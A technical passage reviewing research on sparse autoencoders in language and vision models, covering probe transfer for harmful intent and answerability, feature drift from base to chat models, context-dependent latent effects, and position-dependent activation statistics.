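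The alternative is to train the SAE on text from a single domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on medical text learned more specific and more interpretable medical features than those in Gemma Scope. Because these SAEs left little variance unexplained, the paper also concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. Good reconstruction alone doesn't establish this. In the "lion" example of feature absorption, reconstruction was perfect even though the general latent failed to activate on some inputs that had the feature.

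*FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that SAEs trained on text unfamiliar to the model may learn "fake features", which reflect the dataset rather than the model, and proposes training on text generated by the model itself. The choice of examples within a single dataset also matters. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, random samples preserved reconstruction quality better, while samples chosen for diversity shifted training towards activations with large values and often made the latents easier to describe.

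### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a larger test of whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting prompts in which the user asks for something harmful. This task differs from predicting refusal, because a prompt still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on new data. An ordinary linear probe uses every coordinate of the activation, so it can pick up many small accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few latents can pick up fewer of these differences, and if the latents match the concepts the network uses, it should transfer better.

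The experiments used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with about 4,000 training prompts and about 3,900 out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. The OOD prompts came from other collections and included new ways of disguising harmful requests and new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful.

The dense probe, trained on the raw activations, had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the OOD set. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly as well on held-out prompts of the same kind but, contrary to the team's prediction, did distinctly worse on the OOD set.

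The team then checked whether the SAEs had been trained on the wrong text. This was an obvious possibility for Gemma Scope's chat SAEs, because their training text was ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chats closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked no better than fine-tuning. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference. That is surprising if rarity in the training text was the whole problem, although the team thought their measurements might be too noisy to show a small effect.

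The limit on the number of latents explains only part of the gap. The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's complete reconstruction, which combines all active latents. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the raw activations on familiar held-out prompts, and 0.048 lower on OOD prompts. With the fine-tuned SAE, the OOD drop was 0.039. The reconstruction therefore kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but lost some that mattered on OOD ones.

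A small example shows how this could happen without any change in the network's encoding. Suppose that every harmful request adds a shared direction g to the activation, plus a direction of its own for the type of harm, all perpendicular and of length 1. Harmless requests add none of these. The training data contains four types of harm, and the SAE has one latent for each type, which is active when the dot product of g + (that type's direction) with the activation exceeds 1.5. A dense probe might learn the average of the four harmful activations:

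a = g + ¼(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

The value of a·h is 1.25 on each of the four familiar types and 0 on harmless requests. On a fifth type, with activation g + s₅, it is 1, so the dense probe still detects the harm. But each of the four latents has a dot product of only 1 with the new activation, which is too low to activate it. A probe on those latents is perfect on the training data but gives the fifth type the same score as a harmless request, even though the network encodes harm along g for all five types.

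The comparison may have favoured the dense probe in one respect, because inspecting the SAE's latents helped the team find a problem in the data that they might otherwise have missed. One of the latents that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests, so the dense probe could no longer learn them.

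### Answerability across five datasets

Harmful intent was a case where the dense probe transferred and the latents did not. For *answerability*, whether a question can be answered from the information available, neither did so reliably. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, chose this property because it seems to be one abstract concept that takes very different forms:

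- **SQuAD:** questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer.
- **IDK:** similar questions about much shorter passages.
- **BoolQ:** yes-or-no questions, made unanswerable by pairing them with the passage from a similar example.
- **Equations:** sums such as "n × t" after the prompt has given values for n and u but not for t.
- **Celebrities:** questions about the age of either a famous actor or a person with an invented name.

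The model was again Gemma 2, with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. The researchers used 2,000 SQuAD examples to find the latents that best predicted answerability at the last token. They then fitted a scale and a threshold for each of these latents and tested each one on the other datasets without further fitting.

At layer 31, the best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe. On the other datasets, neither was consistently better. Several latents and the probe did well on equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK. Some of the top latents did fairly well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. All of the top latents did poorly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse at layer 20, where the probe and almost every latent failed on celebrities.

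When the researchers repeated the search separately on each dataset, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy. At layer 20, the latents they found for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were different from those that the SQuAD search had selected. The standard procedure had missed them because it ranks latents by accuracy on one dataset. A latent that responds to undefined variables would not necessarily rank highly on questions about passages, which contain no variables.

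Luck is unlikely to explain these high scores, even with 131,000 latents. If every latent's predictions were random, the best would reach only about 55% on 2,000 examples and about 60% on IDK, the smallest dataset, with 484. But a good score on one dataset doesn't show that a latent represents answerability. A latent for famous names would score just as well on the celebrity questions, as would a latent for missing variables on the equations. The SAE may have split answerability into several narrower latents, or the network may have no general concept of answerability, only narrower ones that happen to match the label.

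Groups of up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single latent. We would expect this if the latents needed for the other datasets respond to things that do not occur in SQuAD, because a search on SQuAD could not then select them.

The linear probes were also unstable. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions and similar accuracy on SQuAD, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made both the probes and the SAE features transfer considerably worse. Rewording the SQuAD instructions in five ways affected neither, so small changes in the prompt are not enough to cause these failures. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that feature splitting and the SAE's training objective are causes. They ran these tests only on Gemma 2, and found no good answerability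 latents in the SAEs they tried for a Llama model.

### Shifts in wording, names and language

A broader comparison suggests that the harmful-intent result was not specific to that task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification datasets and trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For eight of the datasets, they also made or borrowed a shifted version, each with 300 test examples. Two were harder versions of existing tests, one of grammar and one of whether one text answers or implies another. Three changed the language of the prompts, and three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally transferred better to the shifted data than a probe on sparse autoencoder latents.

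They considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The probes might have relied on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the label in the training data, or on relevant latents that did not themselves transfer. To test the first explanation, they took three tasks with poor transfer and, for each, the eight latents that best separated the classes. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUROC on shifted data, but by just 0.024 and 0.052. The third task seemed to need all eight latents. Irrelevant latents therefore explained only a small part of the drop in performance.

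One of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", gave clear evidence for the second explanation. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Its description was too broad because the examples it was based on didn't show that the latent was specific to English.

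A latent that responds to "living room" in English but not to its French equivalent is correct if the label refers to the English phrase, but it misses relevant examples if the label refers to the room in any language. Either way, the lack of response to French doesn't show that the network represents living rooms differently in that language, because a second latent could respond to what the two languages share.

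Irrelevant latents can help find faults in a dataset. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could also find this fault with an ordinary probe, by running it on a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

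### Sparse features that did carry over

Other experiments found better transfer, often with classifiers that used many latents. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope to detect toxic messages in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. They summed each latent's values over the tokens in a message, recorded whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic classifier on these binary values. Classifiers trained and tested on the same language did best, with an F1 score above 0.99 for English. Those trained on English and tested on another language scored moderately lower.

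This is consistent with the "living room" result, since a classifier with access to the whole dictionary can rely mainly on latents that are active in several languages. It doesn't show that SAEs transfer better than ordinary probes, because the comparison probe used only the activation at the last token, whereas the SAE classifier used every token. That difference may matter when an insult comes early in a message.

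In a preliminary test, Gallifant and colleagues applied SAEs trained on text to PaliGemma 2, a related model that also accepts images. The latents were useful for classifying photographs of everyday objects, food and flowers. They therefore carry information about images, but a classifier can use a latent even if it doesn't have the same meaning for images as for text.

For models that process only images, the evidence is mixed. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on activations from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained one linear classifier on the raw activations and another on the latents, and tested both on other images of the same classes. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, CLIP on images with captions, and ResNet, an older network, on ImageNet alone.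 The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, first from raw activations and then from latents.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
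| Artistic renditions | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalization to new kinds of images, though in their results the SAE helped in 5 of the 12 comparisons outside ImageNet. DINOv2 had both the largest gain, nearly 4 points on hard photographs, and the largest loss, nearly 9 points on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. They attribute ResNet's losses to its training only on ImageNet. They also note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on raw activations, so the smaller gains could be due to the training procedure.

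### Feature drift

The most systematic evidence for transfer comes from tests that change the model as well as the text. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on instructions, conversations and human preferences. Researchers had already found that SAEs trained on a base model can reconstruct the chat model's activations fairly well, and had attributed this to the similarity between the two models' activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, that further training changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones.

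The researchers trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using ordinary text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time. Moving from ordinary text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5% with the same base model. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. As in the earlier Qwen experiment, the change of text mattered more than the change of model. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

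To test whether similar activations explain the transfer, they ran both versions of each model on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens. For each, they compared the sets of active latents:

overlap = latents active in both / latents active in either

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The SAE's error on the chat activation was also smaller than the difference between the two activations, so the reconstruction captured something specific to the chat model.

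They then returned to the refusal direction, now in Gemma-2-2B. They took the 64 latents that became most active on harmful prompts in the chat model and combined them to match the direction as closely as possible. The best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The 64 latents chosen in the same way from the base model reached 0.34, and the two sets shared only 5 latents.

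This fits the idea that refusal uses existing latents that were previously active on other inputs. The 64 latents also leave most of the refusal direction unexplained, much as the web-text SAE did in the first experiment. An SAE can therefore reconstruct chat activations well on average and still decompose an important direction poorly.

Changes in latents also may not reflect changes in features. Galichin and colleagues argue that a low overlap must reflect a real reallocation, because the reconstructions remain good. But different sets of latents can give equally good reconstructions, as absorption shows. A modest shift in an activation could also move some latents out of the top 100 and others in. A low overlap shows that the SAE encodes the two activations differently, but it is weaker evidence about what has changed in the network itself.

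### Does the model have a concept of harmful intent?

Faulty latents may not be why the latents transferred poorly in the harmful-intent experiment. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. The first is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. It may be a loose category that depends on the labelers' values, and the dense probe may combine many concepts to match it. Even a perfect SAE would then give poor results with 20 latents. Under this explanation, the team finds it surprising that the dense probe transferred so well.

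The team's other explanations involve flaws in the dictionary. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or may lack some of them, so that the probe has to approximate the missing directions with other latents. The dictionary may also represent accidental differences between datasets as cleanly as it represents harm, in which case limiting the number of latents would not make a probe more likely to use the right ones. The team suspects a mixture of all these causes. This experiment and negative results from other groups led them to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

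The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was a poor test of whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even if they did so perfectly, he argued, a probe on a few latents might transfer no better than a dense one. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but a clear gap suggests the SAE has failed to find the right concepts. He allowed that this might be because harmful intent "isn't a true concept" for the model.

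A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues imagined a model with its own concept, "schmarmful", which agrees with the human label 98% of the time. A dense probe trained on human labels is fitted to the human concept, while an SAE that works properly will find the model's. The commenter suggested testing how well both tools predict the model's later behavior, such as whether it refuses, because the model's own concept might predict that behavior better.

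### Separating the network from the dictionary

These disagreements are hard to settle in a language model because nobody knows its true concepts, so Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, built artificial activations from known directions. They tested SAEs on new combinations of concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data paired 1 with 3. The SAEs failed on the new combinations even though each concept kept its direction throughout, which meant the fixed-code assumption held by construction.

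An SAE can fail in this setting because its encoder estimates the latent values in a single step, using weights that suit the combinations it saw in training. The researchers replaced this step with a separate search for each activation h, choosing the latent values z that minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The search identified the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations, when D contained the true directions, but it did not close the gap when D contained the directions the SAE had learned. The main fault was therefore in the dictionary rather than the encoder. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a search with a dictionary learned by another method did better than a standard SAE on all eight datasets tested.

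The same study shows why a linear probe is an imperfect control. Under superposition, a probe that is perfect on familiar combinations of concepts can fail on new ones even though no direction has changed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with 100 of a million concepts active at once, a search can recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. So a drop in a probe's accuracy on new data doesn't prove that the network has changed its encoding format.

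A latent's success on one dataset is also limited evidence. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a ReLU latent is active on one entire side of its flat boundary, including regions where the dataset has no examples. Even if a latent separates the available examples perfectly, that is therefore weak evidence about how it treats inputs in those regions.

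In the harmful-intent study, the dense probe scored above 0.999 on new prompts. The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in both datasets, so a change of encoding format can't be the main reason the latents transferred worse. However, the training prompts already included several disguises, so the probe might have combined directions from more than one format, as a probe trained on pooled data can.

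The answerability results have more possible explanations because both the latents and the probes failed on some datasets, and Heindrich and colleagues trained on only one dataset at a time. The model might encode one concept in several formats, or it might represent an unknown name and an undefined variable as unrelated things. If changing the activation along the direction found for undefined variables also made the model treat unknown people as known, that would be evidence for a shared concept.

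## One sparse feature with different effects in different contexts

An active latent always adds the same direction to the reconstruction, but its effect on the model's output can vary. Later layers combine that direction with the rest of the residual stream, most of which depends on the context. A latent could therefore respond to the same content everywhere and still affect the output differently on different prompts.

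### Labels based on activating inputs

To label a latent, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the latent is most active, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested such labels in two ways. To test whether a label described what activates the latent, they had a language model write sentences that should activate it according to the label and others that should not. To test whether the label described what the latent does, they held the latent at a high value while the model wrote text, a form of *steering*. A second language model, given only the label, then had to distinguish the resulting texts from texts steered with two random latents.

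Labels based on activating passages did better on the input test than labels based on the words a latent promotes, but generally worse on the output test. The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents from Gemma Scope. The labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. One latent was active mainly on sentences about business competition but promoted the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so neither kind of label alone would cover both.

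These labels also depend on the text collection. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of latents are "dead", meaning they were never active on the text used to label them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the words that such latents promote, and activated 62% of the dead latents they sampled from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. The top passages also don't reveal inputs that a latent misses, such as "short" for a latent that seems to mean "starts with S".

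In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the latents that detect a word are rarely the ones that promote it. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model is most active on "primary", but raising its value barely changes the probability of that word. At very high values the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 strongly promotes "hair", but none of the tokens that activate it most are forms of that word. In the two models tested, detecting latents were common in the first half of the layers and promoting latents in the last third. Latents in the middle tended to do neither.

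### Comparing a latent's effects across contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the effects of the same intervention on a latent are across many contexts, which they call *feature-effect consistency*. They studied three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents: a standard ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE (which fixes the number of active latents) and a Matryoshka SAE.

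For each prompt on which a latent was active, they ran the rest of the model once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once with that latent set to zero. The latent's effect in context c is the difference in the logits:

Δ(c) = logits without the latent − logits with the latent

Both runs start from the reconstruction rather than the original activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error isn't mistaken for an effect of the latent. The vector removed at layer 12 has the same direction every time, so any variation in the direction of Δ must come from the later layers and the final normalization.

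To measure consistency, the researchers scaled each Δ to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. They counted a latent as having a single output direction if this average was at least 0.80. A latent that helps the model copy a word might affect only that word's logit. If two prompts require "apple" and two require "car", two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and the other four have similarity 0, so the average is 1/3. If every prompt requires a different word, the average is 0, even though the latent has the same function each time.

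A low average has several possible causes, so the researchers ran further tests. The effects might lie along one line but with opposite signs, as when steering has opposite effects at different turns of a conversation. They might also form a few clusters or vary within a subspace of at most eight dimensions. The researchers labeled effects "diffuse" if they were spread over many dimensions and "undefined" if they fitted no category. They used up to 64 contexts per latent and required at least eight with a measurable effect.

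### Value-like and pointer-like latents

Hoang and colleagues borrow a distinction from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where a value is stored. A *value-like* latent carries the same information in every context. For example, a latent for Paris may be relevant both to a prompt about the capital of France and to one comparing tourist destinations, so one might expect similar effects in both. A *pointer-like* latent supports the same operation on different content depending on the context, such as copying "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

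They took their value-like candidates from prompts about which country a city is in. An automated search looked for latents whose values, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, make the model answer "Japan" without changing other facts such as the city's language or continent. The pointer-like candidates came from four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt:

- copying the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words
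- looking up which label the prompt assigns to certain words
- applying a rule about invented words ("Every storpist is a stopin")
- translating a word, which also requires knowledge of vocabulary

To qualify for a task, a latent had to be active just before the answer on at least 90% of the examples, consistently across different sets of prompts. This gave 239 selections, with some latents counted more than once because they qualified for several tasks.

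The pointer-like latents affect the answers. In the TopK SAE, zeroing the nine latents selected for the label task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. Zeroing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 94% on average.

The table pools the three SAEs and leaves out value-like candidates with too few measurable effects.

| Effects across contexts | Value-like (10,632) | Pointer-like (239) |
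|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Opposite signs or a few clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| Undefined | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

Value-like latents more often had effects confined to a few dimensions. This was true of 14% of them in the ReLU SAE, 30% in the Matryoshka SAE and 36% in the TopK SAE. But contrary to expectation, almost none of the value-like latents had similar effects across contexts. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might favor other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, depending on the grammar and phrasing.

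The evidence that single directions are rare is stronger than the evidence that the two groups differ. Most latents in both groups were classified as undefined, and the selection rule probably explains part of the difference. To be selected as pointer-like, a latent had to be active across prompts with many different answers, which already made varied effects likely. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Arad and colleagues found few latents that promote particular words in the middle of the model, so single directions may be more common in later layers.

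Even so, the copying example shows that a latent can have a stable role without a stable output direction. A latent with several unrelated roles would also have varying effects, so varying effects alone don't show whether a latent's meaning has changed. A researcher could test a proposed role by using it to predict the effect in each context. If a latent supports copying, removing it should lower the logit of "apple" where the answer is "apple" and of "car" where the answer is "car". The similarity score doesn't test this, because it compares directions across contexts without reference to the right answer. Even if the prediction succeeds, the problem remains for steering, because no single output direction would make the model copy the right word in every prompt.

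### Reading a latent's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out what a latent does from the weights of the SAE and the model, without running the model on any text. They object that labels based on activating passages are correlational, because describing where a latent is active doesn't specify what removing it would change.

They compare the latent's encoder weights with the model's input token vectors to find which tokens should activate the latent. They also multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits to find which output tokens it directly promotes. They classify a latent as *semantic* if its top tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, for example, the top tokens of one latent are forms of "your" in several languages.

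By this test, 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B promote a coherent group of tokens, averaged over layers. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs, and the share for Gemma-2-9B ranges from 10% with stricter cutoffs to 51% with looser ones. The pattern over depth is more robust. In both Gemma models, semantic latents are most common in the early and late layers and least common in the middle. In Llama, which uses separate matrices for reading and producing tokens, early latents match input tokens and late ones match output tokens, so a label based only on promoted tokens would miss the early group.

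Other latents may matter mainly for attention. Each attention head forms a *query* at the current position and compares it with a *key* at each available position to determine where to take information from. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each latent's decoder direction would affect the queries and keys in the next layer. They call a latent a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention would go to ten other latents. Query specialists made up 40% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama. *Key hubs*, which attract a large share of attention from several queries, made up between 1% and 6%. These percentages are rough because the calculation spreads attention across the whole dictionary, whereas only a small number of latents are active at once in a real run. Llama's dictionary is also twice as large, which makes it harder for a few latents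 to receive most of the attention.

Liu and Deng then removed individual latents during real runs. Removing a semantic latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. The median was only 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic latent of similar size that was active at the same position. They also paired query specialists with comparable latents. In every layer tested, removing the specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than removing the other latent in at least 93% of pairs.

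A latent that steers attention can have a definite function without promoting any recognizable group of words. The usual labeling method describes the passages where the latent is active, which may be accurate but leave out its function. It would also be a mistake to conclude that a latent is meaningless because it fails the semantic test. For instance, a latent that represents a token's position in a sentence might not favor any particular words.

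The weight-based account gives each latent one role regardless of context. For output tokens, it counts only the direct path to the logits and omits what the layers in between do with the latent's vector. The removal tests used the passage on which each latent was most active, so they confirm an effect in one favorable context. They are compatible with Hoang and colleagues' finding that the total effect usually varies across contexts.

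### Context dependence in image models

In an image model, researchers can change the context while keeping part of the input the same. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with CLIP, whose image encoder divides a picture into square patches and computes an activation for each. They cut two crops from the same picture, with the second shifted one patch horizontally and one patch vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but different positions and slightly different surroundings.

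For each latent, the researchers took the five images that activated it most and mapped its activity in each crop over the patches that both crops share. They scaled each map to sum to 1 and computed the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other. The *Contextual Dependency Score* is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared grid, averaged over the five images. In CLIP-B/16, the shared grid is 13 patches wide, so its diagonal is about 18.4. A latent whose activity stays on the same patches scores 0, and one whose activity moves five patches away scores about 0.27.

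Most latents had low scores, but a separate group had high ones. In three versions of CLIP, 15% to 32% of latents scored above a cutoff that the researchers set separately for each model. They interpret low-scoring latents as detecting local detail and high-scoring ones as carrying information about the whole scene. The high-scoring latents were especially active on *outlier tokens*, which are patches with unusually large activations, often in plain background. Earlier work had linked these tokens to image-wide information. The researchers found a similar division in three other kinds of image model.

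They then removed each group from the activations and trained new linear probes. In CLIP-B/16, removing the low-scoring latents cut accuracy at naming the main object from 74.8% to 64.9%, and more than halved the score for outlining objects, from 25.9 to 11.7. Removing the high-scoring latents slightly improved both. This model has more than twice as many low-scoring latents as high-scoring ones, so some of the difference may come from removing more latents. In the highest-resolution version of CLIP, removing either group improved object naming, so high-scoring latents can also carry useful information about what is in a picture.

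The score adds information that a label based on top images lacks. A latent labeled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur, and the same photographs could produce that label in both cases. The most active patch doesn't always show what the latent responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "Despair" latent that was most active on a patch of background floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the picture activated it.

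A high score shows that where a latent is active depends on the surroundings, but not that its content has changed. If a latent represents something about the whole scene, the network may store the same content in one background patch in one crop and in a different patch in the next. Position is part of the encoding format, so this would change the format but not the content. The score can't confirm that the content is unchanged, because scaling each map to sum to 1 discards the latent's overall strength, so a latent whose activity halved everywhere after the shift would still score 0.

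## Representations that change as a text gets longer

Each token in a text has more context than the one before it, but an ordinary SAE processes every token's activation separately, with the same weights and sparsity penalty at every position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that this is a poor match for language models, whose activations have different statistics early and late in a text.

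### How activations change with position

The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy at position t, they took the activations at that position from many texts, scaled each to length 1, and calculated

dimension at t = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two texts)

If the activations point equally often along each of n perpendicular directions, the average is 1/n and the formula gives n. In both models, the estimate rose steadily with position.

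As a control, the researchers built a *stationary surrogate*, a version of the data whose statistics are the same at every position. They made it by randomly shuffling the activations within each text. A shuffled text contains exactly the same activations, but each position is as likely to hold a late activation as an early one. The estimated dimension of the shuffled data hardly changed with position, so the rise in the real data depends on the order of the tokens.

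The trend in the dimension is more informative than its value. For Gemma-2-2B on web text, the dimension is between about 90 and 120 in one plot in the 2026 conference version of *Priors in Time*, and below about 10 in another.

The researchers also compared each activation with those a fixed number of tokens earlier. In a stationary sequence, the similarity would depend only on that distance. In the real activations, it also depended on position in the text. The surrogate for this comparison replaces each similarity with the average for its distance, which makes it stationary by construction.

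Finally, the researchers measured how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by earlier activations in the same text. They found up to about 80% of the variance there, with a context of 500 tokens according to the conference version. The calculation picks the best combination of earlier activations after seeing the current one, so this doesn't mean that the model's next activation is 80% predictable. Random directions would also capture some of the variance, so they are the right baseline, and the researchers plot them too. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly. When the researchers trained a network to construct each activation from earlier ones, it explained only 29% to 40% of the variance.

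Later activations could vary in more ways without any change in the encoding format. A late token can reflect the topic, the speaker and earlier events, none of which is available at the first token, and the model may add this information along fixed directions. These measurements therefore challenge the SAE's assumption about how many features are present at once, but not the fixed-code assumption. They also come mostly from middle layers, and final-layer activations can become sparser in long contexts.

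### Why the SAE objective treats positions as independent

Lubana and colleagues derive the SAE's assumption from its loss. For a text with T positions, training minimises

Σₜ ‖hₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

where R is the sparsity penalty. One can read this as a search for the most probable latents given the activations. Let z stand for the latents at all positions and h for all the activations. Bayes' rule then gives

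−log P(z | h) = −log P(h | z) − log P(z) + constant

If the reconstruction errors are Gaussian noise, the term −log P(h | z) is the squared error, up to constants. The sparsity penalty must therefore correspond to the other term, the *prior*, which describes what latents to expect before seeing any activations:

−log P(z₁, …, z_T) = λR(z₁) + … + λR(z_T) + constant

Removing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

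P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

The prior's joint probability is a product of one factor per position, so the latents at different positions are independent. Every factor is the same function, so the latents are also identically distributed across positions. The number of active latents at a position depends only on the latents there, so it has the same distribution at every position. Under this prior, the expected number of active latents is therefore the same for the five-hundredth token as for the fifth.

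The same argument applies to TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per token, so later positions can use more latents than earlier ones, but nothing in its objective favors this.

If a latent for French has the value 1 on ten consecutive tokens of a French text, it adds 10λ to the penalty. Ten isolated French words in ten English texts would add the same amount, even though a token is much more likely to be French if its neighbors are.

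A trained SAE can still have latents that stay active for a whole passage, because a prior is only a starting expectation. If every activation in a French text contains the French direction, activating the French latent each time lowers the reconstruction error. But the SAE can't use the surrounding tokens when the evidence at one token is weak. The derivation therefore shows that the prior doesn't match language, but not how much harm this does in practice.

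### Support switching

The 2025 version also has a geometric argument about what happens when the sparsity budget is too small. The *support* of an activation is the set of latents active on it. Suppose activations lie on a smooth surface, and let m be the number of independent directions in which an activation can move while staying on it. With a fixed support of K latents, the reconstruction can move in at most K directions. If K is smaller than m, one support can't reproduce every movement, so an SAE with a low error has to use different supports for nearby activations. Lubana and colleagues call this *support switching*.

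For example, suppose activations fill a flat disc, so that m is 2, and the SAE has eight latents whose directions are 45 degrees apart. Two activations of length 1, at angles of 20 and 25 degrees, have a cosine similarity of 0.996.

| Budget | Latents for 20° | Latents for 25° | Similarity of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0° latent: 0.94 | 45° latent: 0.94 | 0 |
| K = 2 | 0° latent: 0.60, 45° latent: 0.48 | 0° latent: 0.48, 45° latent: 0.60 | 0.98 |

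Using one latent per activation, the SAE still reconstructs 88% of each activation's squared length. But it uses a different latent for each, so the latent values make the two activations look unrelated. Their relationship is visible only in the decoder, where the two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a dialogue in which Alice asks Bob about last week. Bob describes each day from Monday to Sunday, then begins a sentence with "This Monday". Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the activations in this conversation might also reflect which week Bob is talking about. An SAE with too small a budget would divide the resulting surface into regions with separate latents. Someone looking only at the active latents might not see that Tuesday is next to Monday, or that the two Mondays are related.

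The proof covers only values of K smaller than m, so it doesn't support the claim that switching also occurs when K equals m. In the lower row of the table, K and m are both 2, and the same pair of latents reconstructs both activations exactly, without switching. The conference version omits the result.

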